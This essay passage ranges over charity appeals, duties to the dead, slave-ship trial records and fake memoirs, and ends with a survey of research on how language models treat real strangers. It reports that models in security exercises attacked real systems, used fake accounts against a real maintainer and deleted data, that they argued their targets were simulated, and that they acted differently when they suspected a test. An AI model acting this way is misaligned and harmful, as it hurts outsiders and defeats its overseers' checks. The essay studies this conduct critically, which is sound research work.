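| Generated pictures | The people the charity helps | Existence, and often accuracy | Researchers who collected examples |

A visit was the most reliable check, but few sponsors can fly to Mali. Some of the other checks took little effort. Anyone could have telephoned a hospital to ask how many incubators it had, and Lecic needed only to recognize her own face. Easy checks like these are better at catching a false report than at confirming a true one. An embassy would have no record of most real Syrian bloggers either, so the lack of one counted against Amina only because she had claimed to be American.

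Personal contact was a poor check. In 1998 a World Vision vice-president argued in Christianity Today that sponsors could hold the charity to account by writing to the child or visiting. But the letters the Dixons had and the years of emails Amina's friends had made them more confident, because they didn't know who was writing them.

These cases don't show how often reports deceive people, because they became famous only when someone exposed them. The list leaves out successful deceptions and the many honest appeals that journalists had no reason to cover. One of the Tribune's twelve children was dead, which is about 8%, but with a sample that small, even a random one, the true share could be anything from well under 1% to 38%. Save the Children's figure of at least 24 sponsors in Mali doesn't give a rate either without the number of children it was sponsoring there.

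In 1964 the charity Compassion discovered that some managers of its South Korean orphanages had been sending sponsors forged letters asking for more money. Its new leaders later audited the children on its books. Rideout reports that this audit, in 1966, found that 21% of the children had parents, were not in school as promised and were not in need. That figure describes one charity in one country just after a scandal. Finding out how often ordinary appeals are wrong would require checking a random sample of them, including those that nobody has reason to doubt.

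## Historians, readers and the dead

The Dixons went on sponsoring Abdoul Kone because they didn't know he had died. Historians know their subjects are dead, and many still feel they owe them something. Their concern can meet the existence and accuracy conditions, since a parish register can name someone who died three centuries ago and record some of what happened to them. The effect condition is harder to meet because nobody can feed or rescue the dead.

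### Whether anyone can harm the dead

Suppose a woman guards her good name all her life, and a week after her funeral a neighbour persuades the town that she was a thief. It is hard to say whom the neighbour has harmed. According to Hauskeller (2017), George Pitcher answered in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) that the slander harms the woman who used to be alive, whom he called the ante-mortem person, and not the dead woman in the grave.

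The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) explains how slander is supposed to harm a woman after her death. While she lived, she wanted her reputation to last. The later slander makes it true, even during those years, that it won't last. So she was worse off then, although she had no way of knowing it. Joel Feinberg defended a similar view.

Pitcher's critics suspect that his view lets the present change the past. He replied with an example about Ronald Reagan, who was then president. If the world blew up during the next presidency, Reagan would already be the second-to-last president, though nothing would have travelled back in time to alter him. The example shows that later events can make something true of a person earlier, but not that such a truth can be bad for the person, since being the second-to-last president needn't make Reagan's own life any worse.

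Ernest Partridge thought the dead couldn't be harmed. He held that nothing that happens after people die can alter any moment of their lives, and that frustrating a desire harms people only while they still have it. Derek Parfit answered that this is true of only some desires. Someone who wants to swim tomorrow probably wants to only if they still feel like it then, but a father who wants his daughter to be happy wants it whether or not he is there to see it.

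Harming people is also different from wronging them. Partridge accepted that we can wrong the dead, for example by breaking a promise we made to them, but denied that this harms them. James Stacey Taylor denies that we can either wrong or harm them. The disagreement depends largely on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure and pain count, nothing that happens after her death can harm the woman. If getting what she wanted also counts, the neighbour may have harmed her.

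Even if Pitcher is right, a historian can benefit dead people only by fulfilling wishes they had. Some wanted posterity to know the truth, while others wanted their letters burned. An accurate biography might therefore harm its subject, and nobody knows what most of the dead wanted.

### Duties without anyone to benefit

The historian Antoon De Baets (2004) argued in *A Declaration of the Responsibilities of Present Generations toward Past Generations* that the dead have no rights, because they can't need, choose or claim anything, but that the living have responsibilities to them. He listed eight, including burying people decently, recording their names, respecting their wills, and weighing their privacy and reputation against the public interest before publishing facts about them. His main evidence was that almost every known society treats its dead with respect.

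In 2004 De Baets wrote that the dead have reputations which others can harm. In *The posthumous dignity of dead persons*, De Baets (2023) holds instead that, strictly speaking, nobody can harm, wrong or benefit the dead. In his view, the living attribute dignity to the dead and gain from doing so, because relatives take comfort from a proper funeral and everyone can expect decent treatment in turn. He thinks that all of us owe respect to all the dead, about 100 billion people, but that only particular groups, such as families and archivists, have to protect them. He rejects any state-imposed duty to remember.

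On this account, concern for the dead never meets the effect condition, because any benefit goes to somebody else. That makes it hard to explain what is wrong with some lies. Suppose a historian invents a theft and blames it on a servant who died in 1740 and has no known descendants. If nobody ever finds out, no living person loses comfort or trust. Yet many people would say the historian wronged the servant. De Baets can reply that a habit of lying about the dead would do damage in the long run, but that seems a roundabout reason for not slandering the servant.

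### Regard for people in the records

E. P. Thompson gave the best-known statement of what a historian might do for forgotten people. In the preface to *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), he wrote that he wanted to rescue hand-loom weavers, followers of the prophetess Joanna Southcott and others from "the enormous condescension of posterity". Many later writers had dismissed them as backward or deluded. Thompson argued that because they, unlike his readers, had lived through the upheavals of early industry, their hopes should be judged by their own experience.

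This kind of rescue changes what living people believe about a weaver, which makes their concern for him more accurate. It doesn't raise his wages, and whether it does him any good depends on whether Pitcher is right and whether the weaver cared what posterity would think.

Arlette Farge spent years reading the police archives of eighteenth-century Paris, which contain the words of servants, apprentices and street sellers who left few other traces. She wrote that historians can't bring these people back to life, but that this is no excuse for making them die a second time. In *The Allure of the Archives*, published in French in 1989, she describes the thrill of handling such papers, including a letter that a prisoner in the Bastille wrote to his wife on a scrap of cloth. But she warns that feeling close to someone explains nothing, and that historians who identify with the people in a file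 may stop questioning what they read. Those people were talking to the police, often out of fear, and had good reasons to lie. A lie is still useful evidence of what a frightened apprentice thought an officer would believe.

### Venus

*Venus in Two Acts* (Hartman, 2008) is about a girl who, unlike Farge's Parisians, never had the chance to answer questions. In 1791 the Bristol slave ship Recovery carried about 300 Africans to Grenada, and two girls died on board. Prosecutors charged the captain, John Kimber, with murdering both, and a London jury acquitted him in June 1792. At the trial, a lawyer asked the ship's surgeon whether there had been a girl called Venus, and he said there had. The only other thing anyone said about her was that she had a disease.

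Saidiya Hartman can learn about Venus only through such records, which were also part of what was done to Venus. Merchants could trade people partly because ledgers listed them as stock. Her captors gave her the pet name "Venus", which Hartman thinks made sexual abuse sound agreeable. What was said about her in court helped free the man accused of killing her. Hartman repeats the records' insults if she quotes them, but without them she would lose Venus altogether. A donor who doubts a charity's account of Samira can send someone to the village, but Hartman can't check her records that way, and no autobiography survives by any woman who made the crossing as a captive.

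In an earlier book, Hartman had written about the first girl and given Venus two sentences. She later considered inventing what was missing by imagining the two as friends, one comforting the other as she died. She decided against it because she realized she wanted the story to console herself. It would have been a composite much like the charity's Samira, with a real girl's name attached to an invented friendship.

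The essay describes the scene anyway, as something that could have happened. Hartman calls her method "critical fabulation", which means rearranging what the records contain and imagining what might have been, without pretending to know what is missing. This is honest as long as readers notice the "could have". Someone who remembers only the two girls in each other's arms will have a comforting but false belief about Venus. Hartman also admits that she makes yet another demand on Venus by requiring her life to teach people something.

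### Checking a trial pamphlet

Historians can still learn a good deal about the other girl by asking who produced a source, why, and what else supports it. One account of the trial is a 1792 pamphlet, *The trial of Captain John Kimber*.

Its title page credits the text to an unnamed "Student of the Temple", a trainee lawyer who took it down in shorthand. It covers nearly five hours of proceedings in 36 pages and switches between quotation and summary, so it can't be a full transcript. Its purpose is fairly plain from the introduction, which attacks the slave trade, and the closing remarks, which hint that Kimber was guilty. Other publishers had different aims. Wellcome Collection's *The trial of Captain John Kimber* is a catalogue record for a rival pamphlet, whose title calls the murder "supposed" and adds that the jury "most honorably acquitted" him.

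The student's pamphlet also contains an obvious mistake. According to the surgeon, Thomas Dowling, Kimber had the girl hoisted off the deck by her arms and legs and flogged her. The pamphlet dates this to 22 December, but Dowling also testified that the ship reached Grenada on 28 October. The right month might be September, since the ship sailed on 1 September and Dowling mentioned a severe beating about three weeks into the voyage. But he also said that the hoisting took place about 200 leagues, or 600 nautical miles, from Grenada. If that was on 22 September, the ship averaged only 17 miles a day for the rest of the voyage. A date of 22 October gives 100 miles a day, which is much more likely. The pamphlet alone can't settle the date, though the ship's log might have.

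Stephen Devereux, the third mate, described the hoisting in the same order as Dowling, and both men said that the girl died on the third day. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Devereux admitted that they had often discussed the matter. Dowling had also quarrelled with Kimber, who once put him in irons, and three people testified that Dowling had threatened to ruin or take revenge on the captain. Devereux had sworn two months earlier that he didn't believe the punishment had killed her. The jury decided that neither man was credible and stopped Devereux before he could finish defending himself.

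None of Kimber's five witnesses had sailed on the Recovery, and one was part-owner of the ship. They attacked the characters of Dowling and Devereux but couldn't say what had happened on deck. The student asked why Kimber hadn't called any of his crew, a fair question despite the student's hostility.

Evidence from outside the pamphlet helps answer it. Rogers, in *Murder on the Middle Passage*, used the ship's muster roll, which records the crew's ages, origins and experience, and at least four printed versions of the trial. After Kimber's acquittal, the authorities tried his two accusers for perjury. Devereux's trial revealed that at least six of the crew, which Dowling put at about 26, had been very unhappy about the hoisting and flogging and had seriously considered prosecuting the captain. Others had talked or bribed these six, nearly a quarter of the crew, into silence.

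Kimber therefore very likely hoisted and flogged the girl. The cause of her death is less certain, because she was already ill and the main medical opinion came from Dowling, who was on his first voyage and had a grudge. Rogers has no such doubts and writes that Kimber whipped three people to death, one more than the charges mention.

Nobody recorded the girl's name, where she came from or anything she said. Her reason for not eating is also unclear. Discovering Bristol's *The Kimber case* describes her as refusing food, and Rogers also writes of young women who refused to eat. But Dowling testified that she couldn't eat because she was ill. It was the captain who called her sulky. Her reason may affect whether readers admire her for refusing food or pity her for being ill.

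The student's pamphlet also leaves out the exchange about Venus, which Hartman quotes from another version. Someone who read only the pamphlet would learn that a second girl had died, but not that anyone had called her Venus.

### A memoir of a childhood in the camps

Binjamin Wilkomirski published *Fragments* in German in 1995, presenting it as a memoir of his early childhood as a Jewish boy from Latvia in Nazi camps, including Majdanek. It consists of disconnected scenes, as a small child might remember them, with few dates or places that anyone could check. Reviewers praised it highly, and it won a National Jewish Book Award in the United States.

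In August 1998 the Swiss journalist Daniel Ganzfried reported that Wilkomirski was really Bruno Grosjean, born in Biel, Switzerland, in 1941 to an unmarried mother. A well-off Zurich couple called Dössekker had later adopted him. Wilkomirski replied that he had been smuggled into Switzerland after the war and given another boy's identity. If that were true, Grosjean's birth certificate would belong to the other boy and could not show who Wilkomirski was.

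Wilkomirski's literary agency then asked a historian, Stefan Mächler, to investigate. Mächler traced Bruno through the files from his birth to his foster homes and then to the Dössekkers, and found no sign of a swap. He also found that in 1981 Wilkomirski had accepted an inheritance from Bruno's mother. The German publisher withdrew the book in 1999, and a DNA test later matched Wilkomirski with Bruno's father.

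Laura Grabowski, who described herself as another child survivor, had supported him by saying she remembered him from the camps. She turned out to be an American called Laurel Willson, who had earlier published a false memoir about abuse by a satanic cult. Neither of them had been in the camps, though her support had looked like independent confirmation.

The boy in Majdanek whom readers grieved for did not exist, although the Nazis did murder great numbers of real Jewish children. The real boy behind the book, Bruno, had lost his mother and passed through foster care, and Mächler noticed that some scenes resembled things that had happened to him there. Mächler didn't think Wilkomirski was a calculating fraud, and suspected that he had come to believe his own story. So the book may well express real childhood misery, but readers who pitied its author were wrong about where and how he had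 suffered. The book also gave Holocaust deniers an excuse to question the memories of real survivors.

Wilkomirski said that readers had always been free to take the book as literature. But the publisher was selling it as a memoir, so they could hardly have known that.

### Novels in letters and the rights of man

In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), the historian Lynn Hunt argues that popular novels written as letters taught readers to see real people of another class or sex as having inner lives like their own. Her examples include Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740), about a servant who resists her master, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie* (1761). These novels have no narrator between reader and character, so a gentleman reading *Pamela* spends hundreds of pages with a maid's own thoughts. Hunt thinks that seeing others this way made it easier to believe that all people are equal and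 have rights, as the American and French declarations of 1776 and 1789 proclaimed.

The timing fits fairly well. By Hunt's count, French publishers brought out 8 new novels in 1701 and 112 in 1789. Many readers wrote to Rousseau about how much they had wept over *Julie*, and some wanted to know whether its heroine had really existed.

But many other things changed in the same decades, and nobody can compare eighteenth-century France with an otherwise identical France that had no novels. Hunt connects the new empathy with the abolition of judicial torture, but Frederick the Great largely abolished torture in Prussia in June 1740, a few months before *Pamela* appeared. The legal historian John Langbein had already argued that courts gave up torture because they needed fewer confessions once they could punish people on weaker proof. The modern reading experiments found small and disputed gains,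 which give little reason to expect that novels could transform a society. However, those experiments usually test a few pages, while Hunt's readers spent weeks with Clarissa or Julie.

Samuel Moyn disputes Hunt's view that the novels helped produce human rights. In *The Last Utopia* (2010), he argues that the rights of 1789 were mainly rights that a nation secured for its own citizens. Most people now think of human rights as rights that protect individuals against their own governments and that foreigners can campaign for. In Moyn's account, these became a popular cause only in the 1970s. If he is right, *Julie* appeared about two centuries too early to explain them. Hunt could still be right about the smaller claim that novels helped to make equality seem obvious.

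Sympathy doesn't have to lead to rights. A reader who weeps for a mistreated servant may decide to be a kinder master. In *Sentimental Figures of Empire* (2006), the literary scholar Lynn Festa argued that sentimental writing about enslaved and colonized people often flattered sympathetic readers while keeping those people at a distance. Thomas Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence and recommended Laurence Sterne's novels as the best course of morality ever written, but he held hundreds of people in slavery.

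By the time of Kimber's trial, the British had been reading *Pamela* for half a century. They had also begun to campaign in large numbers for people they would never meet, and Rogers notes that thousands of workers signed petitions against the slave trade. Hunt wants to explain this kind of concern, but a labourer who signed a petition may never have opened a novel in several volumes. He could have learned about the girl on the Recovery from a newspaper report of the speech in which William Wilberforce accused Kimber of murdering her.

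## Tests of how language models treat people

A language model has learned about nearly everyone from what other people wrote, as that labourer may have learned about the girl on the Recovery. Researchers have run the charity experiments described earlier on such models, using the same hungry child. They have also studied several incidents in 2026 in which models working on a task came into contact with real strangers.

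### Rokia and the statistics

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) adapted experiments by Small and colleagues and by Kogut and Ritov for 16 models from nine companies, and collected 51,955 usable answers. Each model had to act as a charity's evaluator and allocate a whole number of dollars from $0 to $5. Some descriptions gave one child's name, age and story, while others gave figures, such as millions of people short of food.

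In the first of ten experiments, the models allocated an average of $4.06 to the child and $3.79 to the people in the statistics (d = 0.223, from 3,726 answers). The human studies of single victims that Lee and Feeley reviewed averaged about 0.10, and correcting for selective publication brought the overall human effect close to zero. But the models differed enormously from one another, as these six show:

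| Model | Named child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, further trained | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

The results vary so widely between models that the average depends heavily on which ones Raiyan included. The values of d can also be misleading, because a model that gives almost the same answer every time can have a large d even when the gap is tiny. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured the statistics by only five cents, which could easily be chance.

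Two versions of Llama 3 70B, one trained only to predict text and the other trained further as an assistant, provide the most relevant evidence on where the pattern comes from. Raiyan argues that further training strengthens the preference for a named victim, since the effect size d rises from 0.47 to 1.38, but calls the comparison suggestive because the versions may differ in other ways. The gap in dollars grew only from 86 cents to 99 cents, and most of the rise in d comes from the assistant version's answers varying less. That version gave the named child the full $5, so its gap might have been larger if the scale had gone higher.

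Results from a pair of smaller Llama models don't help. The base version often failed to answer in the required form, and the trained version gave everyone $5, the maximum. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave everyone $5. A model that does this could be very generous, or it could be ignoring the description.

Asking models to reason step by step before answering made the preference stronger. The gap between the child and the statistics grew from 17 cents to 42, and the effect size (d) rose from 0.15 to 0.41. Raiyan suspects that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes the next one more likely, but hasn't checked this against the models' reasoning. When the instructions told models to reason about lives saved per dollar, the gap disappeared. Because the preference varies so much with the instructions, no single figure can measure how much a model favours identified people.

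Some of the other results resemble the human ones. Like Small and colleagues' participants, models gave more to the child after questions about feelings than after arithmetic ($3.35 versus $2.84). They gave $3.29 when one person needed help and $2.38 when three million did. They also gave more to a named American child than to a named African one ($4.08 versus $3.80).

Other results go the opposite way. A lesson about the identifiable victim effect made people give less to Rokia. The lesson left the models' gifts to the child unchanged and cut their gifts to the people in the statistics by 18 cents, although the models defined the effect correctly about 94% of the time. In Kogut and Ritov's experiment, identifying the victims raised people's gifts to one child but made little difference for eight. Identification raised the models' gifts in both cases, and with full personal details they gave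 almost the same to eight people as to one. When people had to choose between one child and several, they preferred the group. When Raiyan's models had $5 to divide between Rokia and a fund for many people, they gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28.

So the models haven't simply copied the average human donor. They may have learned from charity appeals that a child's story usually comes before a plea for generosity, and further training may have taught them that users like warm answers. They may also have recognized the experiment, because Raiyan used a $5 budget and sometimes the name Rokia, both of which appear in a famous paper that was probably in their training data.

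None of this shows whether a model has any regard for real people. No child would receive the money, and the models lost nothing by allocating it. Even a model that weighed every life equally on this test might do so only because its training rewarded such answers.

### Real targets in a security exercise

Some models have had the chance to harm someone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

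In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that test new software in isolation. One firm's system exposed access details, which the model used to enter that firm's real database.

Mythos 5 writes out its reasoning as it works, and it repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and reported that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the model wrote about its beliefs.

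There are at least three ways to explain such conduct. The model may have falsely believed that nobody real would be affected, like someone in the audience who doesn't try to save Mercutio. It may have judged correctly that somebody would be affected, without this judgment controlling what it did. Or it may have had some concern for the people affected, but too little to outweigh finishing the task. (Words like "believed" and "concern" describe patterns in what a model writes and does, and leave open whether it feels anything.)

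To examine the false belief, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only 1% as a sign of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the rest was real. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but mostly failed to do so during the task.

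Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, much as Niehaus's giver turns down a free report on his project. When a model has a task to finish, it is convenient for it to believe that the people in its way don't exist.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When it added strong signs that the internet was real, just before the model had committed to the harmful plan, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. In one replay, it wrote "proceeding regardless" after noting that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation.

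A false belief is a poor excuse for someone who suspects it is false. A hunter who shoots at a shape in the bushes, thinking it may be a person, has done more than misidentify the shape. Anthropic calls this kind of conduct reckless.

However, in replays where researchers added a line explicitly stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This fits quite well with the giver Niehaus describes, who gives up a comfortable belief only when he has to. It also suggests that the model's beliefs about what was real had some effect on its behavior, at least when it was told explicitly.

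Its answers to questions were less reassuring. Soon after it settled on the plan, up to 88% of its answers admitted that it might be affecting real systems, but almost none did by the time it published the software. When it conceded some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. It also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read (27%, compared with 13%).

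### Telling the model that the person is real

A separate incident led to a more direct test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what AI models can do, was running security exercises with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted harmful code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the stranger to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), nobody was harmed.

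The maintainer, who ran the project, had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5, which had only reports of this person (a short profile, some code and a record of activity), wrote that the maintainer was simulated.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5 from submitting the code. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the submission and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue in a simulation, where it could not hurt anyone. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

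After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it continued the attack on the maintainer just as often as before. With all 16 statements, it continued in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing, so not every run ended in an attempt.

This is hard to explain by a false belief alone, because the model had the relevant facts and could draw the right conclusion from them when asked. The replay therefore bears most directly on the second explanation, that the model's judgment doesn't govern its actions. Mythos 5 was close to the reverse of Smith's European, since it gave the right answer about a stranger and then acted against it.

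The gap between the answers and the attacks needs careful interpretation because they came from separate runs. A direct question makes the model consider the maintainer, but during a task it may never do so. In the runs where a model attacked, it reasoned explicitly about harm only 11–57% of the time, depending on the model. A model that attacks without considering whether anyone is real is better described as failing to make a judgment than as overruling one.

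As it worked, Mythos 5 may also have again reached the false conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. When the researchers questioned it after each step, it gave this answer more and more often, although nothing it had found supported it. The researchers listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for this conclusion, and found no bad arguments that the maintainer was real. One of the 15 was that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI coding tools, as many real programmers' profiles do. In another, Mythos 5 reasoned that no responsible exercise would involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a real person.

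Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish their tasks, though they had no access to the training process. Anthropic, which had access, found no definite cause. It saw some biased reasoning during training, but the rate didn't rise as training went on.

One plain line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays, but 16 statements didn't stop it in AISI's. Timing may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's line came immediately before the model's next step, whereas AISI's statements were in a summary of past work, and the model then had up to 50 turns to return to its plan. In another of Anthropic's tests, a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier. Any regard the model had for outsiders seems to have faded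 quickly as it worked.

### Permission and concern

Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section to the summary that told Mythos 5 not to attack. The model then continued the attack in only three of 25 runs. That is still alarming after an explicit order, but the order did far more to stop the attack than 16 statements about who the maintainer was.

Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar pattern in one of Anthropic's incidents. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. The model copied users' data in bulk and deleted records. When researchers replayed the incident with hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

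Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed it had permission, and a false belief that nobody was real can't explain what it did. People make this kind of mistake too. A demolition crew sent to the wrong address may knock down a house without any ill will towards its owner. But most crews would stop if they saw furniture inside, whereas Opus 4.7 almost never questioned its assumption.

These results suggest that the models' conduct depended more on what they took their instructions to allow than on who would be hurt. This could reflect weak concern for the people affected, but a model with more concern could also act this way if it relied on whoever set the exercise to judge the harm, as a nurse may trust that a doctor has checked a prescription. The replays can't distinguish these explanations because they never varied how much harm the maintainer would suffer. If a model attacked as readily when the damage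 was ruinous as when it was trivial, weak concern would be the better explanation.

A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, is the most likely to have shown some concern. Partway through its attack on outside systems, it recognized a real company's name, declared the company off limits and stopped. But when Anthropic replayed the moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It never backed off when the company name was made up, so the company being real made a small difference. When researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning to say that the target was real, it backed off every time.

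Anthropic also asked this model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it indicated that it wouldn't, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing its plans. In replays where it could end the task without penalty, it always did so shortly after its original target had disappeared. Anthropic takes this as a sign of some reluctance to attack systems that might be real. However, the replays allowed the model to stop if the task had become impossible, as this one had, so it may simply have been following the new instructions.

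The gap between judgment and action also appears outside computer security. Anthropic mentions that in a test where Claude Fable 5 ran a business, it described price-fixing as unethical and then found reasons to take part. Most of the evidence, though, comes from security exercises, where the model's assigned job is to attack something. A model that treats a stranger badly there may behave quite differently when someone asks it for help with a letter.

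### Newer models and models that suspect a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident with other models. Six of the seven in their main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and conduct was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

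They also invented 100 similar exercises and recorded how often each model tried to carry out a harmful attack on an outsider, along with the main reason in its reasoning when it didn't:

| Model | Attempted the attack | Main reason when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
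| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. We can therefore learn little from its restraint about how it would treat a stranger it could easily harm. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs reached a length limit before finishing.

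Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, including in the company's own tests. In its simulated version of the first incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their attacks broke the rules of the exercise but aren't good evidence that the models are indifferent to real people.

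A model that suspects it is being tested can also look better than it is. Mythos 5 considered whether someone was testing its conduct in only 2% of AISI's 100-exercise runs. Newer Anthropic models did so far more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models treat outsiders better or are better at noticing when researchers are watching. Small and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with human donors, and let them fill their envelopes in private.

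GPT-6 Astra is difficult to judge for a different reason. In 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. If it acted on that belief, its 32% figure is weak evidence of what it would do to a real maintainer. However, Mythos 5 had written much the same thing in July, when the maintainer was real.

Models also sometimes suspect that a situation is simulated during ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that such reasoning appeared in 0.76% of the real work its staff gave to a model.

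## Arguments from the human case to AI

Donors can care about Samira after reading one page about her. A language model has read a vast number of such pages, so perhaps it can care about people like her too. Set out as premises, the hope is this:

1. People come to care about strangers through reports alone.
2. Language models learn about people from the same reports.
3. A system that learns to respond as a caring person would can come to care in the process.
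4. So a language model's care could reach real people.

"Care" here means a lasting tendency to act for other people's benefit, whether or not the model feels anything. The conclusion is only that such care is possible. Anyone who relies on a model also needs that care to persist when a stranger's interests conflict with the model's task.

### What reports can teach

The first premise is too strong, because everyone who reads about Samira has already lived among people. Mengzi's method starts from someone nearby, and Lindauer and Singer start from the reader's own child. The giving experiments therefore show that reports can extend existing concern to strangers, but not that reports could create concern in a reader who had never met anyone.

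Byrnes thinks human concern depends on innate responses to people who are present, which then extend to people who are absent. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he traces compassion, friendship and the sense of justice to such instincts. Nobody has deliberately built anything like these instincts into a language model. Beren Millidge has argued instead that empathy follows naturally from the way mammals' brains learn, and that evolution often had to weaken it.

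Byrnes disputes this in *Against empathy-by-default*. Part of his argument, also illustrated by the hidden spider in *Social drives 1*, is that the brain keeps learning and drops a reaction that no reward signal supports. A child might wince at a friend's grazed knee because it looks like their own, but would stop after learning that they feel no pain when the friend is hurt.

That objection has less force against language models. Developers usually release a model without letting it keep learning from each conversation, so a tendency to help strangers won't fade just because helping them brings no reward. Further training could still weaken that tendency, especially training on tasks that a model finishes faster by ignoring other people. Byrnes considers today's language models basically fine, mainly because they imitate people, but he expects trial-and-error training to matter more in future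 systems.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* favors giving future AI systems something like human social drives. It argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI systems probably can too. But it says that nobody yet knows what code would produce the right motives.

The second premise is closer to the truth, although a model reads far more than any person. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion words in sixty years. Anthropic lists ten trillion tokens for Claude Opus 5, which is roughly 7.5 trillion words, or nearly 3,000 times as many. That text probably includes many accounts of lives that no single donor would come across.

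Models also read for a different purpose than donors do. A donor reads an appeal to decide whether to give, while a model first has to predict both the appeal and an indifferent reader's comment below it. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model continuing a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. The model writes that David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to keep track of what both characters want, but it doesn't have to care whether Linda gets the job.

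A model can therefore learn both kindness and meanness from text, and developers rely on further training to bring out the kindness. Much of the argument then depends on the third premise.

### The actor and the grieving man

*Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* rejects that premise with a story. A man is grieving over something terrible that has happened to his parent. A film producer tells an actor to follow the man for a week and copy everything he does, and the actor does it so well that onlookers can't tell which of them is grieving. Then a doctor offers to cure the parent for $100,000. The man pays at once, though it is all he has. The actor refuses the same offer because he was only paid to copy someone.

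The author thinks an AI system that has learned to sound caring would behave like the actor once helping meant giving something up or the system gained much more power. If its goal is to play a kind character, the best world for it might not include us. That world might instead contain a great many digital beings, somewhat like people, who would give it endless chances to be kind in conversation. Such a system would be even less attached to us than a donor who wants to feed whoever is hungry, since it would need only someone to talk to and the donor at least needs hungry people.

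The story works because the actor has a life outside the part. He has his own savings and parents, and we know why he keeps the money. It is less clear what a language model has outside its part. One commenter replied that a model that has only been through its first phase of training has no character of its own behind the ones it plays. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. The system might be a neutral engine that runs the kind persona, a faithful actor who never departs from the script, or an unfaithful actor who changes the part to suit other goals, and only the last of these resembles the man in the story.

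Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin. If it landed heads, the model would solve a problem about dice, and if it landed tails, the model would write a program for poisoning a city's water. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the same model before further training typically gave both outcomes about equal odds. The assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. That suggests the preferences are more than a performance, but it could also mean that the model tilts a story towards what it prefers. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the matter.

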